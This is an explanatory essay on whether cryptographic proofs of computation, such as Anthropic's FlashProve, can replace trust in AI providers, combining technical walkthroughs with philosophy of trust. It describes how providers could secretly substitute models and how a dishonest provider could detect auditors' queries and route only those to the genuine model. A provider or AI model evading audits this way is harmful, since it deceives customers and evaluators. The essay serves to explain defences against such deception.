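# Whether verifiable computation can replace trust in AI developers and systems

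## What a proof of computation shows

Verifiable computation is a family of methods that let one party check that another ran a stated computation correctly, without repeating it. It is needed in AI because users of a hosted language model have only the provider's word about which model answered their question and whether that model produced the published test scores.

A provider may have reasons to serve something other than what it advertises. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), what it serves under a model's name could be a smaller model of the same family, a copy stored at lower precision, a fine-tuned variant, or a different model altogether. Researchers call this model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a partial version, in which the provider saves money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model and leaves most answers unchanged. Song (2026),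 in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that a client also cannot check the hidden instructions that the provider puts before the user's question, or how much the model reasons before it answers.

### The parties and the claim

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, reduce the problem to one equation, Output = Program(Input). The user typed the input and can read the output, so the doubt is about the program. To settle it, the provider acts as the prover, making a claim and supplying a proof. The exact claim that the proof establishes is called the statement. The verifier, usually software on the user's side, checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

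The statement being proved may depend on secret data, which cryptographers call the witness. For a hosted model, the witness is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. If the prover could pick any weights, the proof would show very little, because almost any answer could come from some set of weights. So the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Commitments usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string such that nobody can, in practice, find two inputs with the same string. The provider then proves that it knows weights matching the commitment, and that the specified architecture, run with those weights on the given input, produces the given output.

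The word "know" is needed there because a claim that matching weights merely exist would be nearly trivial. There are far more possible sets of weights than short strings, so many sets must share each string. Proof systems for statements of this kind therefore guarantee that a prover who succeeds actually has the witness, not just that one exists.

Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. For short proofs, soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, since a prover with unlimited power could find a second set of weights that matches the same commitment. When the witness is secret, the proof also needs zero knowledge, which means that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *Sable* (2026)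 describes a proof system for language models whose main proof lacks this property, and estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits auditors of models whose weights are already public. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check, and requires no interaction between prover and verifier.

Every check also has a trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for its result to be valid. For a proof about a hosted model, this includes the verifier program, the machine that runs it, the mathematical assumptions behind the hash function, and whatever links the commitment to the model name on the price list. Even if a proof establishes that the weights behind a commitment produced a particular answer, mathematics cannot show that those are the weights the company tested and advertised.

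### Why checking can cost less than computing

Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. A simple example is a test for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and multiplying them makes up most of a language model's work, so the test suits AI well.

If A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, then AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the prover supplies C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], which has one wrong entry. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. To compute A(Br), the verifier multiplies B by r and then A by the result, so it never has to multiply A by B.

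- With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects.
- With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7) and A(Br) is (19, 43), and Cr is also (19, 43). The error escapes, because the zero in r wipes out the column that holds it.

Only two of the four possible vectors, (1, 1) and (0, 1), expose the error, so a random choice catches it half the time.

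*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a short argument that the test catches a wrong product at least half the time, for matrices of any size. Let D = AB − C, so that the test passes exactly when Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column k. Fix every entry of r except the k-th. Row i of D times r then equals some number s if the k-th entry of r is 0, and s + d if it is 1. These two results differ by d, so at least one of the two equally likely choices gives a nonzero result and exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes a single round with probability at most 1/2, and a correct one always passes. After twenty independent rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

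This derivation holds regardless of where C came from. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same test to products written out by a language model, and the bound is unchanged. Verifiers can also reduce the error per round far below 1/2 by drawing r from a larger set of numbers. Proof systems usually work in a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders after division by a prime. *Maverick* (2026) gives the error in a finite field as at most one divided by the size of the field. With a prime near two billion, one round has a lower error bound than twenty rounds using zeros and ones.

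The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, and a round of the test takes about 3n². For n = 4,096, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and a round takes about 50 million, so twenty rounds take about 1.5 per cent as many as the product. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on three kinds of chip and found that its relative overhead falls in proportion to 1/n. The saving was smaller in the 16-bit number format, because modern chips have special circuits that handle large products more efficiently than the test's thin ones.

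Faster methods than the schoolbook one exist, and for decades many researchers expected that multiplication would turn out to need barely more than n² steps, which would have erased most of the theoretical gap. In November 2026 OpenAI proved otherwise, with a formal version of the proof that a computer can check step by step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records an independent rebuild of that formal proof, which two separate checking programs accepted. The theorem, as Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes it, puts the smallest achievable exponent at exactly 9/4, so the gap between multiplying and checking remains. Chen proved a companion result about the verifier. In exact arithmetic, a checker that makes no random choices and must be right on every input needs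 a number of steps that grows with the same exponent as multiplication itself. The cheapness of Freivalds' test thus comes from the verifier's willingness to accept a tiny chance of error. (Both results concern growth as matrices become very large, and neither changes the speed of any actual chip.)

The test has limits that explain why proofs about whole models need more machinery. It saves no work on the product of a matrix and a single vector, as *Maverick* points out, and a model that writes one word at a time for one user computes many such products. It does save work when the verifier can gather many of these vectors into a matrix. The verifier also needs the matrices, and a commitment to secret weights is not enough to run the test. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor would need the weights themselves, authenticated openings of the commitment, or another kind of proof.

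The prover must also fix the claimed product before learning the random vector. A prover who knew that r = (1, 0) was coming could change the 50 to 51 without being caught. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) runs the test inside protected hardware. It therefore freezes the claimed product before deriving any random vector, and its proof of security fails without that condition.

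### From a program to a system of equations

Most proof systems begin by turning a run of the program into equations. Consider a very small network that multiplies an input u by a secret weight w, adds 3, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, a step called ReLU that is common in neural networks. The first two steps give a = w·u and z = a + 3. The third depends on the sign of z, so the prover supplies an extra value b with b·(b − 1) = 0, which forces b to be 0 or 1, and sets the output to y = b·z. To prove that b matches the sign of z, the prover also supplies t = (2b − 1)·z and shows that t is not negative by writing it in a fixed number of binary digits, each of which must satisfy the same equation as b.

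With w = −2 and u = 4, the correct values are a = −8, z = −5, b = 0, t = 5 and y = 0. To claim −5 as the output, a prover would have to set b = 1, which makes t equal to −5, and no string of binary digits adds up to −5. The output is correct exactly when values exist that satisfy all the equations. A language model requires many billions of equations. Cryptographers call the full list of intermediate values the trace.

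The verifier cannot read the trace, which is far too long and would reveal the weights. Spot checks would not help much. If one entry in a billion were false, a thousand random checks would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The prover therefore encodes the trace so that a single false entry can be detected at almost any point. It treats the entries as values of a polynomial and combines the equations into one identity between polynomials, which holds only if every equation does. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, a false identity holds at a random point with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. The prover must commit to its polynomials before the verifier chooses the point. It then sends their values at that point, with short evidence that the values match the commitment.

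Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and proving a sum requires a further technique. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990, lets a prover show that a polynomial's values at all combinations of 0 and 1 add up to a given total. For example, the four values of g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy are 0, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10, but a cheating prover might claim that the total is 12.

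1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The honest reply is 4x + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, which would give the game away. The cheat sends 6x + 3 instead, whose values add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The cheat's polynomial gives 33 there, where the true one gives 23. The prover must now defend a new false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 33.
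3. The cheat sends 13y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 33. The true polynomial is 13y + 5.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 2, and works out g(5, 2) = 31 without help. The cheat's polynomial gives 36, and the verifier rejects.

A prover that starts with a false claim has to keep making false claims until it makes one that the verifier can check directly. It escapes detection only if a random choice lands on a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree, which in the first round is only x = 0. For a polynomial in 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

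### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

These exchanges require a verifier to be present and ask questions. A provider would have to repeat the exchange with every customer, and the record would convince nobody else, since the two parties could have agreed on the questions beforehand. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a solution in 1986. The prover writes its first message, feeds the statement and that message into a hash function, and treats the result as the verifier's first question. It answers, feeds everything so far into the hash function to get the second question, and repeats this until the proof is complete. The finished proof is a file of the prover's messages. Anyone with the file can later recompute the questions using the hash function and check the answers against them.

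In Freivalds' test, the vector r would come from a hash of A, B and C. A prover who changes the 50 to 51 also changes r, and cannot know the new r until the false product is fixed.

The Fiat–Shamir transform changes how much soundness a proof needs. A live verifier would notice a failed attempt to cheat, but a prover that gets its challenges from a hash function can keep retrying in private. It could try 51 as the false entry, then 52, then 53, until the hash produced vectors that missed the error. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the prover needs about a million tries, which take seconds for small matrices. Designers of non-interactive proofs therefore aim for error probabilities nearer 2⁻¹⁰⁰. They also have to assume that the hash function's output is as good as random for this purpose, and attackers have found proof systems in which it is not.

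### Where the field comes from

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs and zero knowledge in 1985. In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* how to record a long computation so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen parts of the record. Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formally defined verifiable computing in 2010. In their definition, a weak computer hands work to a stronger, untrusted one, and checking the result must take much less effort than computing it. Their construction relied on computing with encrypted data and required far too much computation to be practical. Blockchain developers later did much to make zero-knowledge proofs practical, as Allen and colleagues recount. According to *Sable*, the first proof systems for machine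 learning could handle only small networks. Recent systems such as FlashProve produce zero-knowledge proofs for large language models.

### Four things called verification

People who work on AI assurance use "verification" for several activities. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on one meeting in the field, groups zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and formal verification together, and many would add ordinary auditing. These methods give different kinds of evidence. Suppose a provider announces that its model correctly answered 870 of the 1,000 questions in a test.

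A cryptographic proof can show that the model behind a published commitment gave a particular set of answers to 1,000 test questions, and that 870 of those answers match the answer key. The proof covers only those runs, so it doesn't show how the model would answer another question. It also remains valid if the answer key contains a mistake.

A hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about the software it is running. The chip isolates the program from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own system software, and signs evidence that ties the output to the program's code. A reader of the test scores would check the signature and compare the reported code with the code they expected. Attestation slows the computation much less than a proof does. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a model with eight billion parameters. But the evidence is a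 signature, so its reliability depends on whoever controls the signing. The manufacturer could issue valid attestations for a chip that protects nothing, and the data centre has to keep anyone who might tamper with the hardware away from it. Flaws in the chip can also make attestations unreliable. The ÆPIC Leak, a fault in processor microcode, let ordinary software extract secrets and forge attestations.

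A formal proof covers every possible run of a program. Someone could use a proof assistant such as Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument, to prove that the scoring program counts correctly for any list of answers. The theorem is about the program as written, so it doesn't show whether the provider ran that program on a given occasion. Formal and cryptographic proofs work well together, and Song's system has both, with cryptographic proofs for single responses and 28 Lean modules about the soundness of the protocol and the programs that check it. Formal proof also depends on a specification, the formal description of what the program should do. A reader commenting on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) observed that formal proof does not answer the question "did I write down the right thing?"

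Human auditors can investigate things that nobody has formalised, such as whether the 1,000 questions had leaked into the training data, or whether the company ran the test forty times and published the best result. But their conclusions are judgements, with much higher error rates than a cryptographic proof. Even *API-TAIL*, which automates one narrow audit by testing from outside whether a provider has swapped models, aims only to keep the rate of wrongly accusing an honest provider to 10 per cent or less. Outside tests also have to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider who recognises an auditor's queries can send only those to the genuine model. This does not work if the provider must attach a cryptographic proof to every answer, because each customer can then check the answer they received.

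## What it would mean to replace trust

A customer who checks the proof supplied with each answer no longer has to take the provider's word for which model produced the answer. The customer may have stopped trusting anyone, or may only have begun to trust different people. That depends on what trust is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

To rely on someone is, roughly, to plan on the assumption that they will do a certain thing. Most philosophers think that trusting a person involves relying on them plus something else, and Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) began the modern debate about what else is needed. A person we trust can betray us, which is not true of someone we only rely on. One of Baier's examples is the story that Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours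 might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on him.

Baier argues that trust depends on another person's good will. She defines it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Reliance can rest on almost anything else that makes behaviour predictable, including habit, fear and greed, so it can continue after trust has gone. For example, if someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people who have nowhere else to buy food might rely on security guards to deter another poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect the profits.

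*An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy, 2020) distinguishes expecting *that* someone will do something, which is a prediction, from expecting it *of* them, which holds them to a norm. A woman who has worked late may expect that her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does on such evenings, even though it is her turn. When it is his turn, she may expect it of him while doubting that he will remember. Dormandy reserves the word "trust" for relationships with norms, and counts dealings that rest only on self-interest as reliance. By that standard, a customer who thinks a provider will serve the advertised model because getting caught would be expensive relies on the provider without trusting it. A cryptographic proof gives the customer much better grounds for the prediction, but it doesn't change the provider's obligations.

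Trust may not require good will. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who has criticized the idea that audits can replace trust, pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Later accounts replaced good will with a commitment, or with a readiness to respond to being counted on, but most still limited trust to people and groups of people. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that there is another form of trust, which people can have in objects as well as in each other. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors have written of feeling betrayed by the ground.

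In Nguyen's sense, someone trusts a thing to do a job when they have settled into not asking whether it will do it. They accept straight away that it will work, and they also tend to dismiss doubts about accepting it. Strong evidence can still reopen the question, but minor worries do not. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it to stay alive but does not yet trust it, while an experienced climber gives it no thought. The experienced climber may have excellent evidence about ropes, but Nguyen's account concerns what happens afterwards, when the climber stops asking. Nguyen argues that people need to do this because they have too little attention to keep questioning everything.

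A customer whose software checks a proof with every answer does not trust the provider in this sense, because the customer does not accept the answers without question. Pöll (2024), in *Engineering the trust machine*, similarly holds that monitoring people to reduce one's risk ends the relationship of trust. But the customer will probably accept the software's green tick without question, and so trust the software in Nguyen's sense.

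Confidence is a third attitude, and sociologists have written more about it than philosophers have. It is an assured expectation that comes from experience or evidence, and the person who has it does not feel at the mercy of anyone's choices. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) takes the idea from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Someone who buys a used car sees the risk of getting a bad one, considers buying new instead, and decides to trust the dealer. If the car breaks down, the buyer will accept part of the blame. Most airline passengers make no such decision. They know that planes rarely crash, and they board without weighing the risk.

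Nguyen, Luhmann and Baier use different terms for the same attitude. An experienced climber who gives the rope no thought trusts it in Nguyen's sense, has confidence in it in Luhmann's, and only relies on it in Baier's.

### The dispute over "trustless" blockchains

People have argued at length about whether cryptography can replace trust, mostly in connection with blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers so that nobody can alter it alone. The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 proposal for Bitcoin described electronic transactions "without relying on trust". More recently, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote *The Trustless Manifesto* with two colleagues. It urges developers to build systems that rely on mathematics and consensus instead of people or platforms, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto'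 and the return to first principles*.

De Filippi and her co-authors think blockchains produce confidence in how a system will behave. In early 2020, anyone who understood Bitcoin's rules could predict that the network would issue 12.5 new coins about every ten minutes, and no central bank could change that. But the prediction holds only while the people involved in the network act properly. A few core developers decide which changes enter the code. Miners, who add new entries to the ledger in return for payment, could collude. Most users also depend on the companies that run exchanges and digital wallets. De Filippi and her co-authors conclude that the technology reduces the need to trust any one of these parties, but users still have to trust the network as a whole.

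A theft in 2016 showed how much could depend on those people. Hope and Ludlow (2025), who advocate government by blockchain, describe it in *Farewell to Westphalia*. About 11,000 people had put $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum with no employees or managers. Its contracts were programs that would pay out automatically after the shareholders voted. On 17 June someone used a flaw in the code to take about $50 million. Some people argued that the thief should keep the money, having done only what the software allowed. A month later, most of Ethereum's miners adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors. Those who refused carried on with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

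The ledger had been permanent only because nobody had chosen to change it. Hope and Ludlow describe the outcome as "a reassignment of trust". They add that investors who could not read the code had to depend on whoever reviewed it for them. A program could test the code, but that program would need testing too, and so on until a person had to do the checking.

In *How Implicit Assumptions on the Nature of Trust Shape the Understanding...*, Jacobs (2020) argues that people who call blockchains trustless and their critics are often not talking about the same thing. On a demanding account of trust such as Baier's, users do not trust miners at all, because they expect miners to act only out of self-interest. Many critics use a less demanding account, on which any positive expectation about how someone will act counts as trust, and so they find trust throughout the system. The two sides also have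 different systems in mind, since Nakamoto was describing the protocol, whereas critics include the exchanges, the developers and the users who cannot read code. Jacobs thinks the trust-free description is reasonable for the protocol on a demanding account of trust, but that enthusiasts have applied it far more widely.

I think this explains only part of the disagreement, since some critics would object to the word even if everyone agreed on its meaning.

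*What does it mean to trust blockchain technology?* argues that calling these systems trust-free hides the moral side of relying on them. If investors in The DAO, for example, had trusted nobody, then nobody would have let them down, and it would be hard to say who owed them a remedy.

Jacobs advises stating which account of trust one is using. In the debate about AI, most people want to know whether they must take a software company's word, not whether the company has good will. In this sense, people trust a source about a claim when they accept it on the source's word, would be worse off if it were false, and have no evidence of their own that would reveal that.

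### The replacement thesis as an argument

The replacement thesis holds that verification can make trust in AI developers and systems unnecessary. Four premises would support it:

1. We need to trust a developer only for claims we cannot check.
2. A sound proof lets us check a claim without relying on the prover's honesty.
3. The claims that matter can be written as provable statements.
4. The checking itself needs no trust.

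If the first three conditions are true, nobody needs to trust developers about the claims that matter. The fourth rules out having to trust someone else in their place.

To refute premise 1, a critic needs a case in which someone can check everything a developer claims and still has to depend on its judgement. Baier's account of trust suggests where to look. She treats trust as a three-part relation in which one person entrusts another with something valuable, usually with some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has gone beyond that discretion, but parents have to allow some because they can't write instructions for everything that might happen in an evening. Similarly, a hospital might check that every answer came from the approved model and still need the provider to act sensibly when a researcher reports a dangerous flaw. Patients may come to harm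 before the provider has made any claim about its response that the hospital could check.

A defender could reply that the provider should commit to fixed rules in advance. The DAO's investors tried something like this, but when the rules produced a result few of them could accept, people used their judgement anyway. So Premise 1 is plausible for routine services, but much less so where customers need the provider to deal with surprises.

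Premise 2 is the safest of the four, because it nearly follows from the definition of soundness. A counterexample would only show that the proof system was not sound. In practice, it is hard to know whether a given system is sound, because that depends on both its mathematics and its code. The premise also covers only the statement being proved, so a company can still surround a true statement with misleading advertising.

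Premise 3 is false if even one important claim cannot be turned into a provable statement. "This model is safe for teenagers" is a good candidate, since people disagree about what it means. Even a precise statement may not cover everything people want to know. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe a system that lets a bank prove to an auditor that an approved model produced certain credit scores, without revealing the model. They point out that the bank could keep proving things about the approved model while running a different one in production. Defenders of the replacement thesis can weaken the premise to say that *some* important claims are provable, but then trust becomes unnecessary only for those claims.

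Premise 4 fails if people who accept the result of a check depend on work they have not examined. Nearly everyone is in that position. Few users could read a verifier's code, let alone judge the mathematics behind it, and the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that even experts depend on one another in this way. Public code has an advantage over a company's private assurances, because anyone with the skill can read it. But a user who accepts the code for that reason is still relying on competent strangers to have read it and reported any problems they found.

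### Two forms of the relocation thesis

The relocation thesis holds that verification only moves trust onto other people and things. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that their own method "doesn't completely eliminate the need for trust, but it relocates it". The auditor relies on the soundness of the proof system and on the link between the proof and the files under audit, rather than on the bank's honesty. The auditor also has to assume that the proof software is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the machine that runs it. With some proof systems, the auditor must also trust the people who generated the public parameters.

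In the weak form of the thesis, some trust always remains after verification. This contradicts premise 4, but verification could still be very useful. In the strong form, the amount of trust never falls, so a customer who pays for proofs ends up trusting just as much as before. Scaramuzza and colleagues do not claim the strong form, since they say their protocol narrows trust as well as relocating it.

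An everyday case can help test both forms. A shopper is buying a 500-gram piece of cheese at £20 a kilo, but she distrusts the grocer's scale. If it reads 5 per cent too high, it will show 525 grams, and she will pay £10.50 instead of £10. So she buys a small scale from a manufacturer with no stake in the sale, brings it to the shop and weighs the cheese again.

The weak form is true of her. She has not inspected the sensor in her scale and would not know what to look for. She could test the scale with a brass weight, but then she would depend on whoever made the weight.

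Whether the strong form is also true depends on the account of trust. On Baier's account, trust has fallen, because the shopper no longer needs the grocer's good will to get a fair weight and can rely on the manufacturer's wish to sell more scales. On Nguyen's account, trust may well have risen, because she was suspicious of the grocer's scale and will probably read her own without questioning it within a few weeks. Yet she is harder to cheat than before, so her state of mind is a poor measure of what she has gained. How exposed she is would be a more useful measure, and three comparisons help to assess it.

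### Whose interests are involved

The grocer gains 50p from each false reading. The manufacturer earns the same whatever the cheese weighs, and would lose customers if its scales were wrong. The shopper now depends on the manufacturer, which does not profit from the error, instead of the grocer. She would have gained much less if the grocer had lent her a second scale.

The same comparison applies to AI. A developer profits from a high test score, while the people who write an independent proof library usually have no reason to care about the score. If the developer also wrote the verifier, or chose and paid its reviewers, the customer still relies on people with much the same interests. With hardware attestation, the customer relies on a chip manufacturer, which may have no stake in which model answers a question. That advantage disappears when the provider designs its own chips.

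### How many parties must fail together

At first, a bad scale in the shop was enough to cheat the shopper. Now her own scale must also be wrong, in the same direction and by about the same amount. But a second check adds little if it shares its faults with the first. Suppose that one grocer's scale in 20 reads high, and that one in 200 scales from the manufacturer of hers has an error that would hide the overcharge. If the two errors are independent, the chance that she is overcharged without noticing is about 1 in 4,000. If instead both scales contain the same sensor, and one batch of sensors in 200 has a fault that makes both read high, the chance is at least 1 in 200, which is twenty times as high.

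The number of participants can therefore be a misleading measure of how widely power is shared. Thousands of people mine cryptocurrency, but De Filippi and her co-authors report that in September 2019 the three largest groups of Bitcoin miners controlled nearly half of the network's computing power. When an inconsistency between two versions of the software split Bitcoin's ledger in 2013, the largest groups agreed among themselves which branch would survive. This repaired the system, but it also showed that they could override everyone else.

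Proofs raise a complication, because a failure in any one part of the trusted base can be enough to make a false proof pass. Scaramuzza and colleagues' auditor depends on five things: the proof system, the link to the files, the software, the machine and, in some cases, the public parameters. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw, there is a chance of about 4.9 per cent that at least one does. That looks like an argument for the strong form, since the auditor used to depend on the bank alone. However, a flaw does no harm of this kind until someone exploits it. If one bank in 20 is dishonest, the chance of a dishonest bank and a usable flaw together is about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 when the auditor simply took the bank's word. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the bank had no hand in making the parts. A bank that could plant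 its own flaw would bring the risk back towards 1 in 20.)

### Whether a failure would be noticed

A shopper with only the grocer's scale would probably never notice an extra 25 grams. With two scales, she sees that the readings disagree. She may not know which one is wrong, but she can refuse to pay until she finds out. The second scale thus leaves her better off on all three comparisons. This refutes the strong form as a general claim, because some ways of moving trust also reduce her exposure.

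Noticing a problem requires someone to keep looking, and Nguyen's account helps show why. Once the shopper stops questioning her scale, it could drift by a few grams a year without her realising. Similarly, a company that installs a verifier and never reviews it could fail to notice that the verifier has become unreliable.

A system can also do well on one comparison and badly on another. Some proof systems need public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs. To prevent this, designers can have many people each contribute a share of the secret, so that a forger would need every share. If a hundred people take part, the system is safe as long as one of them destroys their share. This is about as good as one could hope for on the number of parties that must fail together. But if all hundred shares leaked, forged proofs would pass the same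 check as genuine ones, and nobody could tell them apart by looking at them.

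## Proving which model gave an answer

The best case for replacing trust with verifiable computation is model substitution, in which a provider runs a different model from the one it advertised. Whether the advertised weights produced an answer is a yes-or-no question, so the claim is easy to state exactly and leaves the provider no discretion. The customer also has little other evidence, since a cheaper model's text may look much the same.

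Others besides the model's developer could swap the model or alter its answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services, which pass customers' requests on to various models and might swap one for another to cut costs, and attackers who tamper with the text before it reaches the user. A company might also secretly use a more expensive model to inflate its performance results, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

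In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces a zkSNARK for a language model's reply. Its developers include researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL, and StarkWare, which builds proof systems for blockchains.

### How FlashProve works

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has made public. 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news article, draws on the technical report to describe the four stages of the work.

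The provider first commits to the weights, once per model. This takes about 39 minutes on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At the speed of Anthropic's test, a single H100 would need nearly five years to prove that many. Each customer needs to download about 6.5 MB of data for the commitment only once.

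The provider then answers questions as usual, sending each reply straight to the customer and keeping a record of the prompt and the reply.

Separate hardware generates the proof after the reply. The prover reruns the model on the recorded text and saves the intermediate values, including the results of the matrix products and the rounding that follows them. It uses these values to prove that the committed weights produced the reply. Because the system relies on hash functions, it needs no public parameters made from a secret. Razzaq (2026) writes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic expects the proofs to withstand quantum computers.

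Much of the system's speed comes from Maverick's design. In many of the model's layers, a small component called the router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to one of 128 sub-networks, called experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert. Each token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and FlashProve records just the experts that ran. The proof must also show that the router chose correctly, because otherwise a dishonest provider could send every token to whichever expert gave the result it wanted. The choice of expert stays secret because it could reveal something about the weights.

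Finally, the customer checks the proof. The verifier program needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but not the weights or a graphics chip. The proof is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 threads of an ordinary processor and about 21 seconds on one thread, so a laptop should do nearly as well as a server.

A bug in the prover may make its proofs fail or leak something about the weights, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, so the customer doesn't have to trust the prover's code. The customer does have to trust the verifier's code, and FlashProve's formal proofs cover the protocol as its developers wrote it in Lean, not the fast program that most customers would run.

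### What one proof covers

FlashProve's best-known figure is a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. This counts every token in each request's window, including the prompt. Each window in the test held 1,024 tokens, and the prover handled 24 requests together in about 223 seconds, which gives 24 × 1,024 / 223, or about 110 tokens per second. In the main test, as 凤凰网 explains, each proof checked only one token of output, the first one after the prompt. The system therefore checked about one output token every nine seconds.

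In a further test, the developers checked every token of the replies, and the proofs took no measurable extra time. The speed was about 39.1 reply tokens per second. If a batch again took about 223 seconds, that is roughly 360 reply tokens per request.

The extra checks add so little work because the reply already exists when the prover starts. To write a reply, a model has to run once for every token, since each token depends on the ones before it. Given a finished text, the model can calculate its scores for the next token at every position in a single pass. The prover has to prove this pass anyway, and checking another position only adds a comparison between the token in the reply and the scores. If every token in the reply is the model's top choice given the prompt and the reply tokens before it, the whole reply is what the committed model would have written.

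That argument works only if the model always picks its top choice. Many services use sampling instead, drawing each token at random but giving likelier tokens a better chance. If each sampled token has a 90 per cent chance of being the model's top choice, the chance that all 360 tokens are top choices is about 3 in 10¹⁷, so an honest provider would almost always fail the check. A provider could in principle commit to its random numbers in advance and prove each draw as well, but FlashProve does not currently cover sampled replies.

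FlashProve also requires a version of the model that calculates with integers, because proof systems need exact arithmetic. Most providers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so results can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order varies with the graphics chip and the number of requests it is handling, so the same model can give slightly different scores when run twice on the same input.

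The floating-point and integer versions of a model sometimes produce different text. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point version gave a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer version gave 8. If the versions disagreed on one token in a hundred, only about 3 per cent of genuine 360-token replies would match completely. A customer who found a mismatch would have to work out whether someone had tampered with the reply or the arithmetic had merely differed. The provider can avoid this by serving customers the integer model, if its quality is good enough.

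The other restrictions mostly affect the companies whose customers would benefit most from such proofs. A window of 1,024 tokens holds about 750 English words, while leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, which developers of closed models often keep secret too. The verifier also needs the whole input, so a company that puts confidential instructions before the user's question would have to reveal them.

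The short window also makes some proposed uses awkward. Anthropic suggests that a software developer could prove that a model had used at least a million tokens to look for flaws in a patch and found none. With the present limit, the developer would have to divide the search into nearly a thousand pieces. The proofs would total about 18 GB, and checking them one after another would take a customer more than four and a half hours. The model could also process only a few pages of code at a time, which is a poor way to look for subtle flaws.

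### What a proof costs

Anthropic compared the GPU time needed for proving with the GPU time needed to run Maverick on eight H100s using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Making the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as the model's first pass over the same requests, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The model reads all the text at once in that first pass, which takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply one token at a time. The ratio for a request with a long reply would therefore probably be lower than 72.

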